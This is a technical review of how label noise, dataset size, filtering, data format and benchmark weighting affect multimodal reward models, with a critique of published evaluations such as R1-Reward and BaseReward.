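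Flip rates also vary between pairs. Suppose half of 100,000 pairs have clean labels and the other half have a flip rate of 40%. The average is 20%, so by the table the set is worth 36,000 clean pairs. A builder who knows which half is noisy can do better by deleting it, because the clean half alone is worth 50,000 pairs and the noisy half only 2,000. *When Human Preferences Flip* applies this idea in the training loss by estimating a flip probability for each pair and giving the pair no weight when that probability is one half.

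Errors can also cluster. When an instruction in VLFeedback has four answers, each answer appears in up to three pairs. If GPT-4V misreads the image while rating one answer, as many as three labels can be wrong, so counting pairs overstates how much independent evidence the dataset contains.

Finally, the table compares datasets by how much information they carry, and a task may need very little. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. By the rule, these carry only as much information as 400 clean pairs. Yet DPO with a loss corrected for flipped labels reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning, the result was 0.99 with clean labels, 0.78 with noisy labels, and 0.94 with noisy labels and the corrected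 loss.

### How quickly more pairs stop helping

Returns diminish even when every label is right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains why with a simple model, in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 ln m) better than the average one. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so it can't support a larger gain than picking the best of those. If only a share p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, the limit is

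gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

A second limit, σ√(2K), applies if training or selection may move the answering model by a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The effective limit is the smaller of the two.

The paper tests this on text. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the ground-truth labels for up to 300,000 pairs. Smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. With clean labels, the gain followed √(ln M) with an R² of at least 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit). With Bradley-Terry noise in the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96 for the two smaller models. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly.

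Based on this curve and the exchange rate, random noise should matter little in a large dataset. Going from 600 to 300,000 clean pairs raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the 300,000 pairs are equivalent to 108,000 clean ones, which lowers √(ln M) to 3.40 and removes about a seventh of the improvement.

### Comparisons at equal size

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues compared data from their own pipeline with four public datasets. For each public dataset, they trained one reward model on its pairs and another on an equally large random sample of their own data.

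| Public dataset | Pairs | Overall accuracy, public data | Overall accuracy, own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

Enlarging their own dataset from 50,000 to 337,000 pairs added only 1.2 points, or about 74 test pairs, and most of that gain came by 83,000 pairs. Its smallest sample beat all four public datasets, including those more than six times its size.

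The lead is smaller in mean accuracy, at 3.1 points over MM-RLHF and 9.6 over MMPR. Public data also did better on some individual benchmarks. Training on RLAIF-V gave 77.9% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 76.3% for the same number of the authors' pairs. Some of that benchmark's test pairs come from RLAIF-V, so the training data resembles the test data even though Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples.

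Random label noise can't explain these gaps. Agreement between GPT-4V and people suggests that roughly 14% of VLFeedback's labels are wrong. Even if 30% were wrong, its 317,000 pairs would be as informative as about 51,000 clean ones. Training on 50,000 of Zhang and colleagues' own pairs gave a score of 77.5%, compared with 72.7% for VLFeedback. Something else must account for the 4.8-point difference, and perhaps for more, since Zhang and colleagues' labels also contain errors.

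Systematic errors and text-only shortcuts are two possible explanations, but the datasets also differ in ways unrelated to labels. Zhang and colleagues drew their prompts from training sets on charts, documents, mathematics and safety. Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77% of the test pairs, also has sections on mathematics and safety. Their answers come from models such as GPT-5-chat and InternVL3.5, whereas VLFeedback's come from 2023 models. A reward model may learn more from their dataset because its answers are better and its prompts are more relevant to the test.

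Relabelling the same 317,000 VLFeedback pairs with the new pipeline would isolate the effect of the labels. The closest existing evidence is the iterative loop, where cleaning five public datasets raised accuracy by 5.0 points with almost the same prompts and answers. This supports a large role for labels but doesn't show how much of each gap in the table they explain. Data may be useful even without labels, since Li and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, got larger gains from unlabelled web text paired with images than from an equal number of RLAIF-V pairs.

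### One reward model per dataset

*BaseReward*, from September 2025, contains the broadest comparison of training sets. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on eleven datasets, six of them text-only, and tested each model on the same three multimodal benchmarks. The table shows nine of the eleven datasets. The last column gives the average of the published benchmark scores, weighted by the number of test pairs.

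| Training data | Type | Pairs | Published multimodal average | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Images | 200,000 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | Text | 300,000 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback, largest gaps | Text | 63,000 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Mixed small sources | Text | 63,000 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
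| RLAIF-V | Images | 83,000 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| MMPR v1.2 | Images | 2,000,000 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| SHP | Text | 348,000 | 54.9 | 52.2 |

A model trained on 200,000 R1-Reward pairs scored ten points higher in the published average than one trained on ten times as many MMPR pairs. That lead depends on one small benchmark, so it is not clear evidence that label quality matters more than dataset size. The R1-Reward data include pairs from MM-RLHF, and the model trained on them scored 89.4% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, against 64.1% for MMPR. MMPR was ahead on the other two benchmarks, by 78.7% to 75.6% on VL-RewardBench and by 69.8% to 61.7% on Multimodal RewardBench. MMPR therefore ranks first on overall accuracy, and R1-Reward ranks second from last.

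The paper's tables are also inconsistent. One lists R1-Reward at 61.7% on Multimodal RewardBench, and another lists it at 67.9%. R1-Reward's overall accuracy would be 70.1% with the higher figure, still behind MMPR. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang et al.) reports a similar problem in the finished BaseReward model's results on VL-RewardBench. The category scores imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, but the reported figure is 82.2%. Differences of a few points in this study are therefore weak evidence.

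The UltraFeedback comparison is more informative about quality because both sets come from the same source. UltraFeedback contains scores for several text answers per prompt, and the smaller set keeps only the pairs with the largest score difference. Its 63,000 pairs did about as well as all 300,000 in the published average and slightly better on text benchmarks (76.9 against 75.3), but 2.3 points worse in overall accuracy. Choosing pairs with a large score difference makes reversed labels less likely and excludes near-ties. The sizes suggest that the smaller set has one pair per prompt and the larger set almost five. If so, the selection removed extra comparisons for the same prompts and kept nearly all the prompts, which is much less risky than deleting four fifths of the prompts.

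A text-only result also suggests that label quality can matter more than dataset size. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports better results from training a 2-billion-parameter model on 20,000 human-labelled samples in HelpSteer2 than on 240,000 GPT-labelled samples in UltraFeedback.

Dataset size predicts little across the whole table. SHP, the Reddit dataset where Cleanlab flagged nearly half the labels, has 348,000 pairs but comes last in both columns.

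MMPR may be an exception, as it apparently still benefits from more pairs at a size where *DT2IT-MRM*'s own data had stopped improving accuracy. Training on 337,000 MMPR pairs gave an overall accuracy of 65.9% in *DT2IT-MRM*, and training on 2 million gave 71.5% in *BaseReward*. The two papers used different base models and reward heads, but *DT2IT-MRM* had the stronger setup, which makes the rise more striking. With the same 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs, its reward model scored 73.2% and *BaseReward*'s scored 67.1%.

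### What a larger pool adds

No single dataset in the *BaseReward* study was best at everything. MMPR and RLAIF-V pushed accuracy on hallucination pairs above 90%, R1-Reward was strong on reasoning, and text data helped with safety and mathematics. So Zhang and colleagues pooled seven datasets, for a total of 2.8 million pairs. The resulting model beat the best single-dataset model on every benchmark:

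| Benchmark | Best single dataset | Pool of 2.8 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 78.7% (MMPR) | 82.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 71.4% (Olmo-2 and mixed sources) | 72.8% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 89.4% (R1-Reward) | 91.8% |

This is the best evidence for size in the multimodal literature, although variety and size increased together. The gain also has a limit. DT2IT-MRM's curated set is a third as large, but it gave an overall accuracy of 79.0% with the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 75.2% for BaseReward. In text data, Liu and colleagues found that 12 million extra uncurated pairs didn't improve on their initial model.

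Extra pairs help most when they cover something new. On text benchmarks, training on the full mix in *BaseReward* did no better than training on its text-only part, which is about a fifth as large. Text can also substitute for scarce multimodal data. *MSRL* (2026) first trains a generative reward model with reinforcement learning on abundant text preferences, then adapts it with much less multimodal data. The paper presents this as a way to keep scaling without collecting more image pairs.

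A large pool of preference data can still have too few examples of a particular task, such as coding. Despite its 2.8 million training pairs, BaseReward scored 50.3% on the coding pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, about what guessing would get. DT2IT-MRM scored 52.6%. Both papers attribute the low scores to a lack of code-related training pairs. Pooling may even have hurt, since training on the R1-Reward data alone gave 57.2%. MMPR, which supplies about 70% of the pool, gave only 41.8% on its own.

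A 2024 experiment on VLFeedback shows the same kind of dilution. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on the whole dataset with DPO, its safety did not change significantly, because few of the pairs involve red-teaming prompts. Training on the red-teaming pairs alone raised the average safety score from 5.71 to 7.19. A builder who wants a model to learn a rare skill may therefore need to increase that skill's share of the training pairs as well as the number of pairs that teach it.

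Li and colleagues also varied the amount of data. The model scored 45.7 on MM-Vet before training on VLFeedback, 45.1 after training on 20% of it (about 80,000 pairs), and 49.9 after training on all of it. They conclude that returns don't diminish and that more AI feedback should bring further gains. But training on 20% brought no benefit on this test, and performance barely moved with smaller amounts. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the smaller runs also had fewer training steps, which could explain why they didn't help. The experiment trained an answering model, and reward models may respond differently.

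In an early equal-size comparison from the same paper, Li and colleagues trained on the 1,400 human-corrected examples of RLHF-V and on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. RLHF-V reduced hallucination but lowered scores on MM-Vet and on the reasoning part of MME. The VLFeedback pairs improved MM-Vet and perception scores and left the others roughly unchanged. Human corrections are probably more accurate than GPT-4V's ratings, but RLHF-V covers only one kind of error, and VLFeedback's wider range of prompts mattered more here.

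### What filters take away

Filtering can create gaps in coverage, because a reward model contradicts correct labels most often where its own judgment is poor.

A hypothetical dataset has 98,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 coding pairs, with 10% of the labels in each group flipped at random. A filter deletes every pair whose label disagrees with a model's judgment. The model judges 90% of the ordinary pairs correctly but only half of the coding pairs.

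| | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Coding, before | Coding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 98,000 | 80,400 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels | 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 10% |
| Worth in clean pairs | 62,700 | 76,500 | 1,280 | 640 |

The filter works well on ordinary pairs, but on coding pairs it deletes half the data without changing the error rate. Average accuracy would probably still rise, hiding the loss, because coding is such a small part of the whole.

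Even 640 is an overestimate, because the label of every remaining coding pair matches the model's guess. If the model guesses by picking the longer program, the longer program is the chosen one in all 1,000 pairs, and the next reward model will learn to prefer longer programs.

Filtering removes minority tastes in the same way, because an accurate model of the majority contradicts them. It can also remove hard pairs, whose value depends on which model is trained on them. In the text experiments on data selection, larger models could use more of the hard pairs, so a set filtered for a small model may lack examples that a larger successor could learn from. Storing the deleted pairs costs little.

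Real filters show hints of this problem. Yang and colleagues' 2,500 low-entropy pairs matched the full set's overall accuracy but did worse on hallucination until the team sorted the pairs. The loop in *DT2IT-MRM* carries less risk because it sends contradicted pairs to judges and deletes only ties. For coding pairs, running the programs would settle many labels without a judge. Builders who delete pairs can count deletions by category and inspect any category that loses far more than the rest.

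### The same labels in a different format

*DT2IT-MRM* keeps the number of pairs and their labels fixed in one experiment. Each example in a preference dataset for image generators has a text prompt, two generated images, and a human vote for the better one. A reward model for answers about images can't use this data directly because the responses it scores are text.

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, solve this by swapping the roles. The image becomes the input and the prompt becomes the response, so the loss compares the same text next to two different images:

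loss = −log σ( r(better image, prompt) − r(worse image, prompt) )

Zhang and colleagues instead put both images in the input, in random order, with the prompt and an instruction to compare them. The two responses are "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and "Image 2 is better than Image 1", and the loss is the usual one for two responses to the same input.

They trained one reward model on each version of the same 50,000 pairs.

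| Format | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | 46.0% | 55.0% | 47.6% | 53.0% |
| Two-image comparison | 56.5% | 65.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% |

Ten points is more than they gained from a nearly sevenfold increase in the size of their own data. The benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two texts for a given image, and only the second format trains that kind of decision. The second format also rules out text-only shortcuts, because both responses use the same words and the random order of the images makes each equally likely to be right. A model without the images could do no better than guess.

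Even in a good format, though, these pairs don't replace judgments of written answers. The same number of pairs from the main pipeline gave 77.5%. Adding 133,000 recast pairs to the 337,000 from that pipeline raised overall accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%, or about 43 more test pairs judged correctly.

Jin and colleagues' own tests show that training on data that doesn't match the benchmark can lower a model's accuracy. Their benchmark states a criterion for each comparison and allows ties. Training only on preferences between generated images and videos lowered their base model's accuracy on image questions from 51.9% to 45.8%, while training on the full mix of 317,000 pairs raised it to 60.2%. When they left out the 69,000 pairs that state a criterion, accuracy fell to 49.8%, below the base model's, even though 248,000 pairs remained.

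## Whether better benchmark scores mean a better reward model

Nearly all the evidence for curating multimodal preference data is benchmark accuracy, and the same results can show an improvement or a decline depending on how the benchmarks are averaged. In *DT2IT-MRM*, adding five uncleaned public datasets to the initial training pairs lowered overall accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5% but raised mean accuracy from 81.0% to 81.7%.

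### Weighting and sampling error

Zhang and colleagues report these scores for each version of their training data, in percent.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench (1,247 pairs) | Multimodal RewardBench (4,711) | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (170) | Mean | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial pairs | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| With uncleaned public data | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
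| After round one of cleaning | 82.1 | 79.4 | 82.4 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| After round two | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 80.5 |

With the uncleaned data, the reward model gave about 240 fewer correct answers on Multimodal RewardBench and 15 fewer on VL-RewardBench, but 14 more on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Overall accuracy, which counts every pair once, therefore fell. The mean of the three benchmark scores still rose, because MM-RLHF-RewardBench is the smallest benchmark and 14 more correct answers raised its score by more than the other two scores fell combined.

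This also makes the mean noisier. For the final model, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.0 points on overall accuracy and 1.7 points on the mean. Almost 80% of the mean's sampling variance comes from the 170 pairs of MM-RLHF-RewardBench, where the margin is 4.6 points. Even that margin is too small, because the 170 pairs probably share only 46 prompts.

The final model got 152 answers right on this benchmark, six fewer than the model trained on uncleaned data. If the two models disagreed on 16 pairs, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more about one time in five, so the drop is not good evidence that cleaning did harm.

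Overall accuracy is the better summary here, but it doesn't show which benchmarks improved. Compared with the initial pairs alone, the cleaned public data added about 55 correct answers on VL-RewardBench, eight on MM-RLHF-RewardBench and none on Multimodal RewardBench. Both benchmarks that improved draw test pairs from the datasets that Zhang and colleagues had added. On Multimodal RewardBench, the largest of the three, the uncleaned data had lowered accuracy, and cleaning only brought it back to its earlier level.

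### Five hundred pairs with the same correct answer

Multimodal RewardBench largely determines overall accuracy, so its unusual features matter. The most unusual is its safety category, which Chen and colleagues excluded from their tests because the preferred answer is "Unclear" in every pair. The published category scores and totals imply that this category has about 500 pairs.

A reward model can get nearly all of these pairs right by favouring short answers, or nearly all of them wrong by favouring long ones. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues trained models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters using the same recipe. The smaller model scored 99.8% on the category and the larger scored 18.7%. In repeated runs, the smaller model gave lower rewards to longer answers, while the larger model gave them higher rewards.

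A swing of that size changes overall accuracy by 6.7 points, more than the 5.0-point gap between cleaned and uncleaned data in *DT2IT-MRM*. The final DT2IT-MRM model scores 93.7% on the category. If training on the uncleaned data had lowered accuracy there to about 47%, that alone would explain the 240 lost answers. This is plausible because in *BaseReward* a model trained on R1-Reward's data, which include MM-RLHF and VLFeedback, scored only 38.2% on safety. Zhang and colleagues give category scores for their finished models but not for the ablation, so readers can't check this.

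Other weightings don't solve this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a text benchmark, gives its six domains equal weight so that a large domain can't dominate. Weighting the seven categories of Multimodal RewardBench equally would raise the weight of the "Unclear" pairs from 11% to 14%.

### Test pairs from the same source as the training data

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a held-out part of MM-RLHF. Its answers come from the same models as the training pairs, and its labels come from the same annotation project, so a reward model trained on MM-RLHF has an advantage on the benchmark even if no pair appears in both sets. A model trained on MM-RLHF alone did very well on this benchmark but barely beat guessing on VL-RewardBench. In the DT2IT-MRM loop, accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench fell slightly in the first round and rose by seven points in the second round, which added MM-RLHF.

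VL-RewardBench has the same problem with RLAIF-V, and there the overlap includes test pairs. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap the RLAIF-V training set. Models they fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on those pairs, while models that had never trained on them scored 60% to 64%. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other 921 pairs. Leaked pairs can therefore add four to five points to an overall VL-RewardBench score.

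Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples from the DT2IT-MRM training data, and Chen and colleagues did the same with theirs. Removing copies still leaves the shared style, prompts and answering models in place, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest how much that matters. They fine-tuned six models as judges on 142,000 pairs from public datasets, including RLAIF-V, POVID and MMPR, and tested them before and after. The table gives accuracy in percent and excludes the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench.

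| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 55.3 → 70.1 | 56.2 → 59.9 | 46.0 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.8 → 75.9 | 63.0 → 64.8 | 50.0 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 → 77.2 | 65.7 → 65.4 | 50.8 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.1 → 75.6 | 63.3 → 66.1 | 47.3 → 51.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 39.9 → 72.6 | 57.0 → 62.3 | 45.7 → 44.1 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 75.9 → 81.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 48.0 → 51.2 |

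Public preference data raised VL-RewardBench scores by 6 to 33 points, but Multimodal RewardBench scores by at most 5 and M-JudgeBench scores by at most 4. A general improvement in judging should have raised scores on the last two benchmarks more.

M-JudgeBench scores still have room to improve. When Chen and colleagues added 13,000 purpose-built pairs of right and wrong reasoning to the training data, scores rose by another 4 to 12 points, while VL-RewardBench scores changed by −0.7 to 3.6 points. The same team designed the pairs and M-JudgeBench, and both mix short and long answers in much the same way, so this gain may also be specific to its source.

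General-purpose models can also change rank from one benchmark to another. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on five benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude 4.6 Opus on VL-RewardBench, 86.5% to 74.4%. Yu and colleagues mark Gemini's scores on VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench as possibly contaminated, meaning that the model may have trained on the test pairs. On the other three benchmarks, Claude was ahead on average, 74.7% to 72.1%.

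### Faults in published evaluations

When Zhang and colleagues re-tested R1-Reward, it scored far lower than in its original evaluation. The original evaluation always placed the chosen response first, so a judge that always answered "1" would have scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues also call the original code for extracting verdicts unreliable. The published score on Multimodal RewardBench is 82.2% with the safety category and 80.1% without it.

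| Benchmark | R1-Reward as published | Re-tested in *DT2IT-MRM* |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 71.9% | 50.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 82.2% | 53.0% |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 80.6% | 47.7% |

Position bias alone is unlikely to explain drops this large. If a judge picks the first response on a share b of the pairs regardless of content, a fixed order inflates its score by b/2. A drop of 21 points on VL-RewardBench would therefore mean that R1-Reward ignored content on 42% of the pairs and did little better than guess on the rest. But R1-Reward doesn't judge at random. On M-JudgeBench, it recognised 79.8% of the planted misreadings of images, compared with 54.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Part of the drop probably comes from missing verdicts, caused by repetitive loops in R1-Reward's responses. If so, the re-test measures both how often R1-Reward finishes an answer and how accurately it judges.

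*BaseReward* contains an arithmetic error. It reports a total of 82.2% for the finished model on VL-RewardBench, but the model's category scores imply 86.1%. The paper's row for R1-Reward has the same problem, with a reported total of 71.9% where the category scores imply 77.2%. *BaseReward* and *R1-Reward* share a lead author.

A wrong weighting is a plausible cause. The paper's totals for R1-Reward and three versions of BaseReward are all within half a point of what weights of 24%, 33% and 43% would give, but the benchmark's actual weights are 15%, 60% and 25%. If the category scores are right, BaseReward beats DT2IT-MRM on VL-RewardBench by 2.6 points instead of losing by 1.3. It would still be well behind in overall accuracy, at 76.0% against 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't settle this by running the model because its developers haven't released it.

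The comparison of training sets in *BaseReward* has a related flaw. For the image datasets, the "overall" VL-RewardBench score is the unweighted average of the three category scores. Weighting each category by its number of pairs raises MMPR's score from 78.7% to 84.4%. With this weighting, pooling seven datasets improves on MMPR alone by 1.7 points rather than 3.5.

As of early December 2026, neither team appears to have published a reply. The scores of other reward models have been reproduced more closely. Yu and colleagues tested Skywork-VL Reward separately and got 73.5% on VL-RewardBench and 74.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, within half a point of the figures in *DT2IT-MRM*. Skywork-VL Reward is discriminative, so the order of the responses can't affect its scores, and it always returns a usable score.

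### Wrong labels in the tests

Benchmarks can contain reversed labels too. If a random fraction e of the test labels is reversed, a perfect model scores 1−e, and the gap between any two models is multiplied by 1−2e. With 5% of labels reversed, a perfect model scores 95% and a real lead of ten points appears as nine. Random errors of this size rarely change which model comes first, but systematic errors can, because they favour models that learned the same mistakes.

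Nobody appears to have published a full label audit of the three multimodal reward benchmarks. In text data, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 Anthropic-HH test pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of those to be errors. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The error count therefore depends heavily on how much agreement an auditor requires.

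*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models to look for wrong labels. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties. Of the items the audit flagged in seven text benchmarks, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Good judgment can't explain this higher agreement with wrong labels, so the audit suggests that the model had trained on the test data or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

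The same check would be especially useful on VL-RewardBench, because four small models had all disagreed with the label on most of its pairs. Any wrong labels that the human checkers missed lower the scores of accurate models. But as *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) notes, models from different companies make correlated errors, so an audit that relies only on other models can't prove that a label is right.

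### Results from use

Reward models are used to pick or train better answers, and there is some evidence that benchmark scores predict how well they do this. In *VL-RewardBench*, Li and colleagues used generative judges to pick answers on MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about images. They report a correlation above 0.9 between the accuracy of those answers and the judges' scores on the benchmark. A correlation this high is easier to get when the judges range from weak to strong, so it is weaker evidence about two versions of one reward model that differ by a few points.

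Zhang and colleagues compared DT2IT-MRM with Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward, an older discriminative model, in two tests of practical use. In the best-of-4 test, three models each answered questions from three benchmarks, and the table gives the average gain over the nine results. In the DPO test, each reward model chose the preference pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Best-of-4, average gain | DPO, LLaVA-in-the-Wild | DPO, LLaVA-Wilder | DPO, MMHal-Bench |
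|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 66.6% | 1.3 | +3.8 | +3.5 | +0.18 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.9% | 5.1 | +1.9 | +2.2 | +0.11 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 80.5% | 9.0 | +5.9 | +12.4 | +0.25 |

DT2IT-MRM came first throughout, so its higher accuracy corresponds to better results in use. The order of the other two depends on the task. Skywork-VL Reward beat IXC-2.5-Reward in eight of the nine best-of-4 comparisons but did worse on all three tests after DPO.

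These results compare whole reward models, which differ in their base models and training data as well as in curation. Running the same test on the DT2IT-MRM version trained on uncleaned data would have isolated the effect of cleaning, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

The DPO comparison also lacks a version with randomly chosen pairs. Li and colleagues included one in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, which trained a small Qwen3-VL model on pairs of its own answers. Before training, 44.6% of the model's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. Training on randomly ordered pairs lowered this to 41.2%, and pairs with verified labels did no better, at 41.4%. Pairs picked by a reward model lowered it to 39.0%, but they also made the captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for errors. Improvement after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the reward model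 chose well.

Yu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of curation. They had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answer each training question 32 times and formed preference pairs from these answers in two ways. One compared final answers with the known result. The other had a judge score every answer against a rubric, a checklist written for each question. They then trained the model on each set of pairs with the same DPO recipe.

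| Training pairs | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| Chosen by final answer | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Chosen by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

Training on pairs chosen by final answer made the model worse at the kind of question they came from, even though the answer key is usually right. The rubric also checks intermediate facts, which a comparison of final answers misses, and requires a clear gap in quality between the two answers. The result therefore reflects better selection as well as better labels. The choice of pairs clearly affects the model's performance, but this experiment doesn't test whether benchmark scores would have predicted the difference.

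### A reward model trained on edited captions

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested the link between benchmark scores and usefulness more directly in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their reward model uses no human preference labels. They freeze a Qwen3-VL model and average its internal state over the words of a response to get a vector h. A small head then computes the score w·h. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the head has 2,048 trainable parameters.

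The chosen responses are image captions from the web, and the rejected ones are mostly the same captions with a simple edit. An edit may replace a colour, number, size or position, append the end of another caption, or reorder the sentences. A smaller share of rejected responses are captions of other images. A program makes 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

With so few parameters, the effect of the data on the reward is easy to describe. Let d be the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors in a pair, β a scaling constant and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. In the simplest case, the best head satisfies

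w = (β/λ) × average of σ(−β w·d) d

The head therefore points in the direction of a weighted average of the differences, with more weight on pairs it still ranks poorly. If most of the edits change colours, the head mostly learns to detect wrong colours.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, reading h from six layers below the top scored 5.8 points higher than reading it from the last layer. The largest head, on a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Li and colleagues chose the layer using labelled pairs from Multimodal RewardBench, so only the other benchmarks are an independent test.

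They also compared edited captions with RLAIF-V, using 15,000 pairs of each and the 2-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy in percent. The five-category scores leave out safety and short visual questions.

| Training pairs | What was trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without RLAIF-V overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one word edited | Head only | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
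| Captions with mixed edits | Head only | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Head only | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Language model and head | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

With the language model frozen, a head trained on edited captions scored three to four points higher on Multimodal RewardBench and two to five higher on VL-RewardBench than one trained on RLAIF-V. The captions are more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's responses, so the head also trained on more text. When Li and colleagues unfroze the language model, RLAIF-V overtook the edited captions on the five categories and came within two points on the pairs without overlap. RLAIF-V therefore contains useful information that a small head can't learn on its own. Most reward models are trained with all or most of their parameters unfrozen, so the frozen comparison is a poor guide to choosing their training data.

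#### Similar scores, different strengths

Li and colleagues then sorted the edited-caption pairs by how much each edit lowered the caption's CLIP similarity to the image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

| Training edits | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | Hallucination pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least visible to CLIP | 59.7% | 72.0% | 63.4% |
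| Most visible to CLIP | 60.3% | 78.4% | 56.8% |

The two heads have almost equal overall scores on Multimodal RewardBench, but the second is 6.4 points better at judging hallucination and 6.6 points worse at judging reasoning. A curator who compared only the overall scores would call the two datasets interchangeable. Visibility itself may not be the cause of these differences. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all pairs the edit comes later, so the "least visible" edits are partly just edits near the end of the caption.

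Benchmark rank also did not predict which reward model would choose better answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions. The smaller reward model picked a correct answer for 77.6% of the questions and the larger one for 74.0%, although the larger one scores higher on VL-RewardBench and on the five categories. When a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, the smaller reward model scored 74.2% and the larger one 76.2%.

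#### Training on the answering model's own errors

The last experiment used training pairs built from the answering models' own outputs. Simple programs checked captions for objects that weren't in the image and checked answers to questions against known results. Li and colleagues paired correct outputs with wrong ones for the same prompt, which gave 3,462 pairs, and trained a new head on them.

The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object, averaged over two answering models and two sets of prompts. In every row except the first, each caption was chosen from 16 samples.

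| Caption | With an absent object |
|---|---|
| The model's default caption, no selection | 37.1% |
| Picked by the larger head trained on edited captions | 39.7% |
| Picked by the head trained on checked errors | 32.1% |
| Best possible pick | 7.7% |

The new head lowered the rate by 5.1 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), and by 4.1 points on prompts from a set that Li and colleagues had left out of training. The head trained on edited captions picked slightly worse captions than the default, even though it scores higher than the new head on VL-RewardBench, at 68.2% versus 61.5%.

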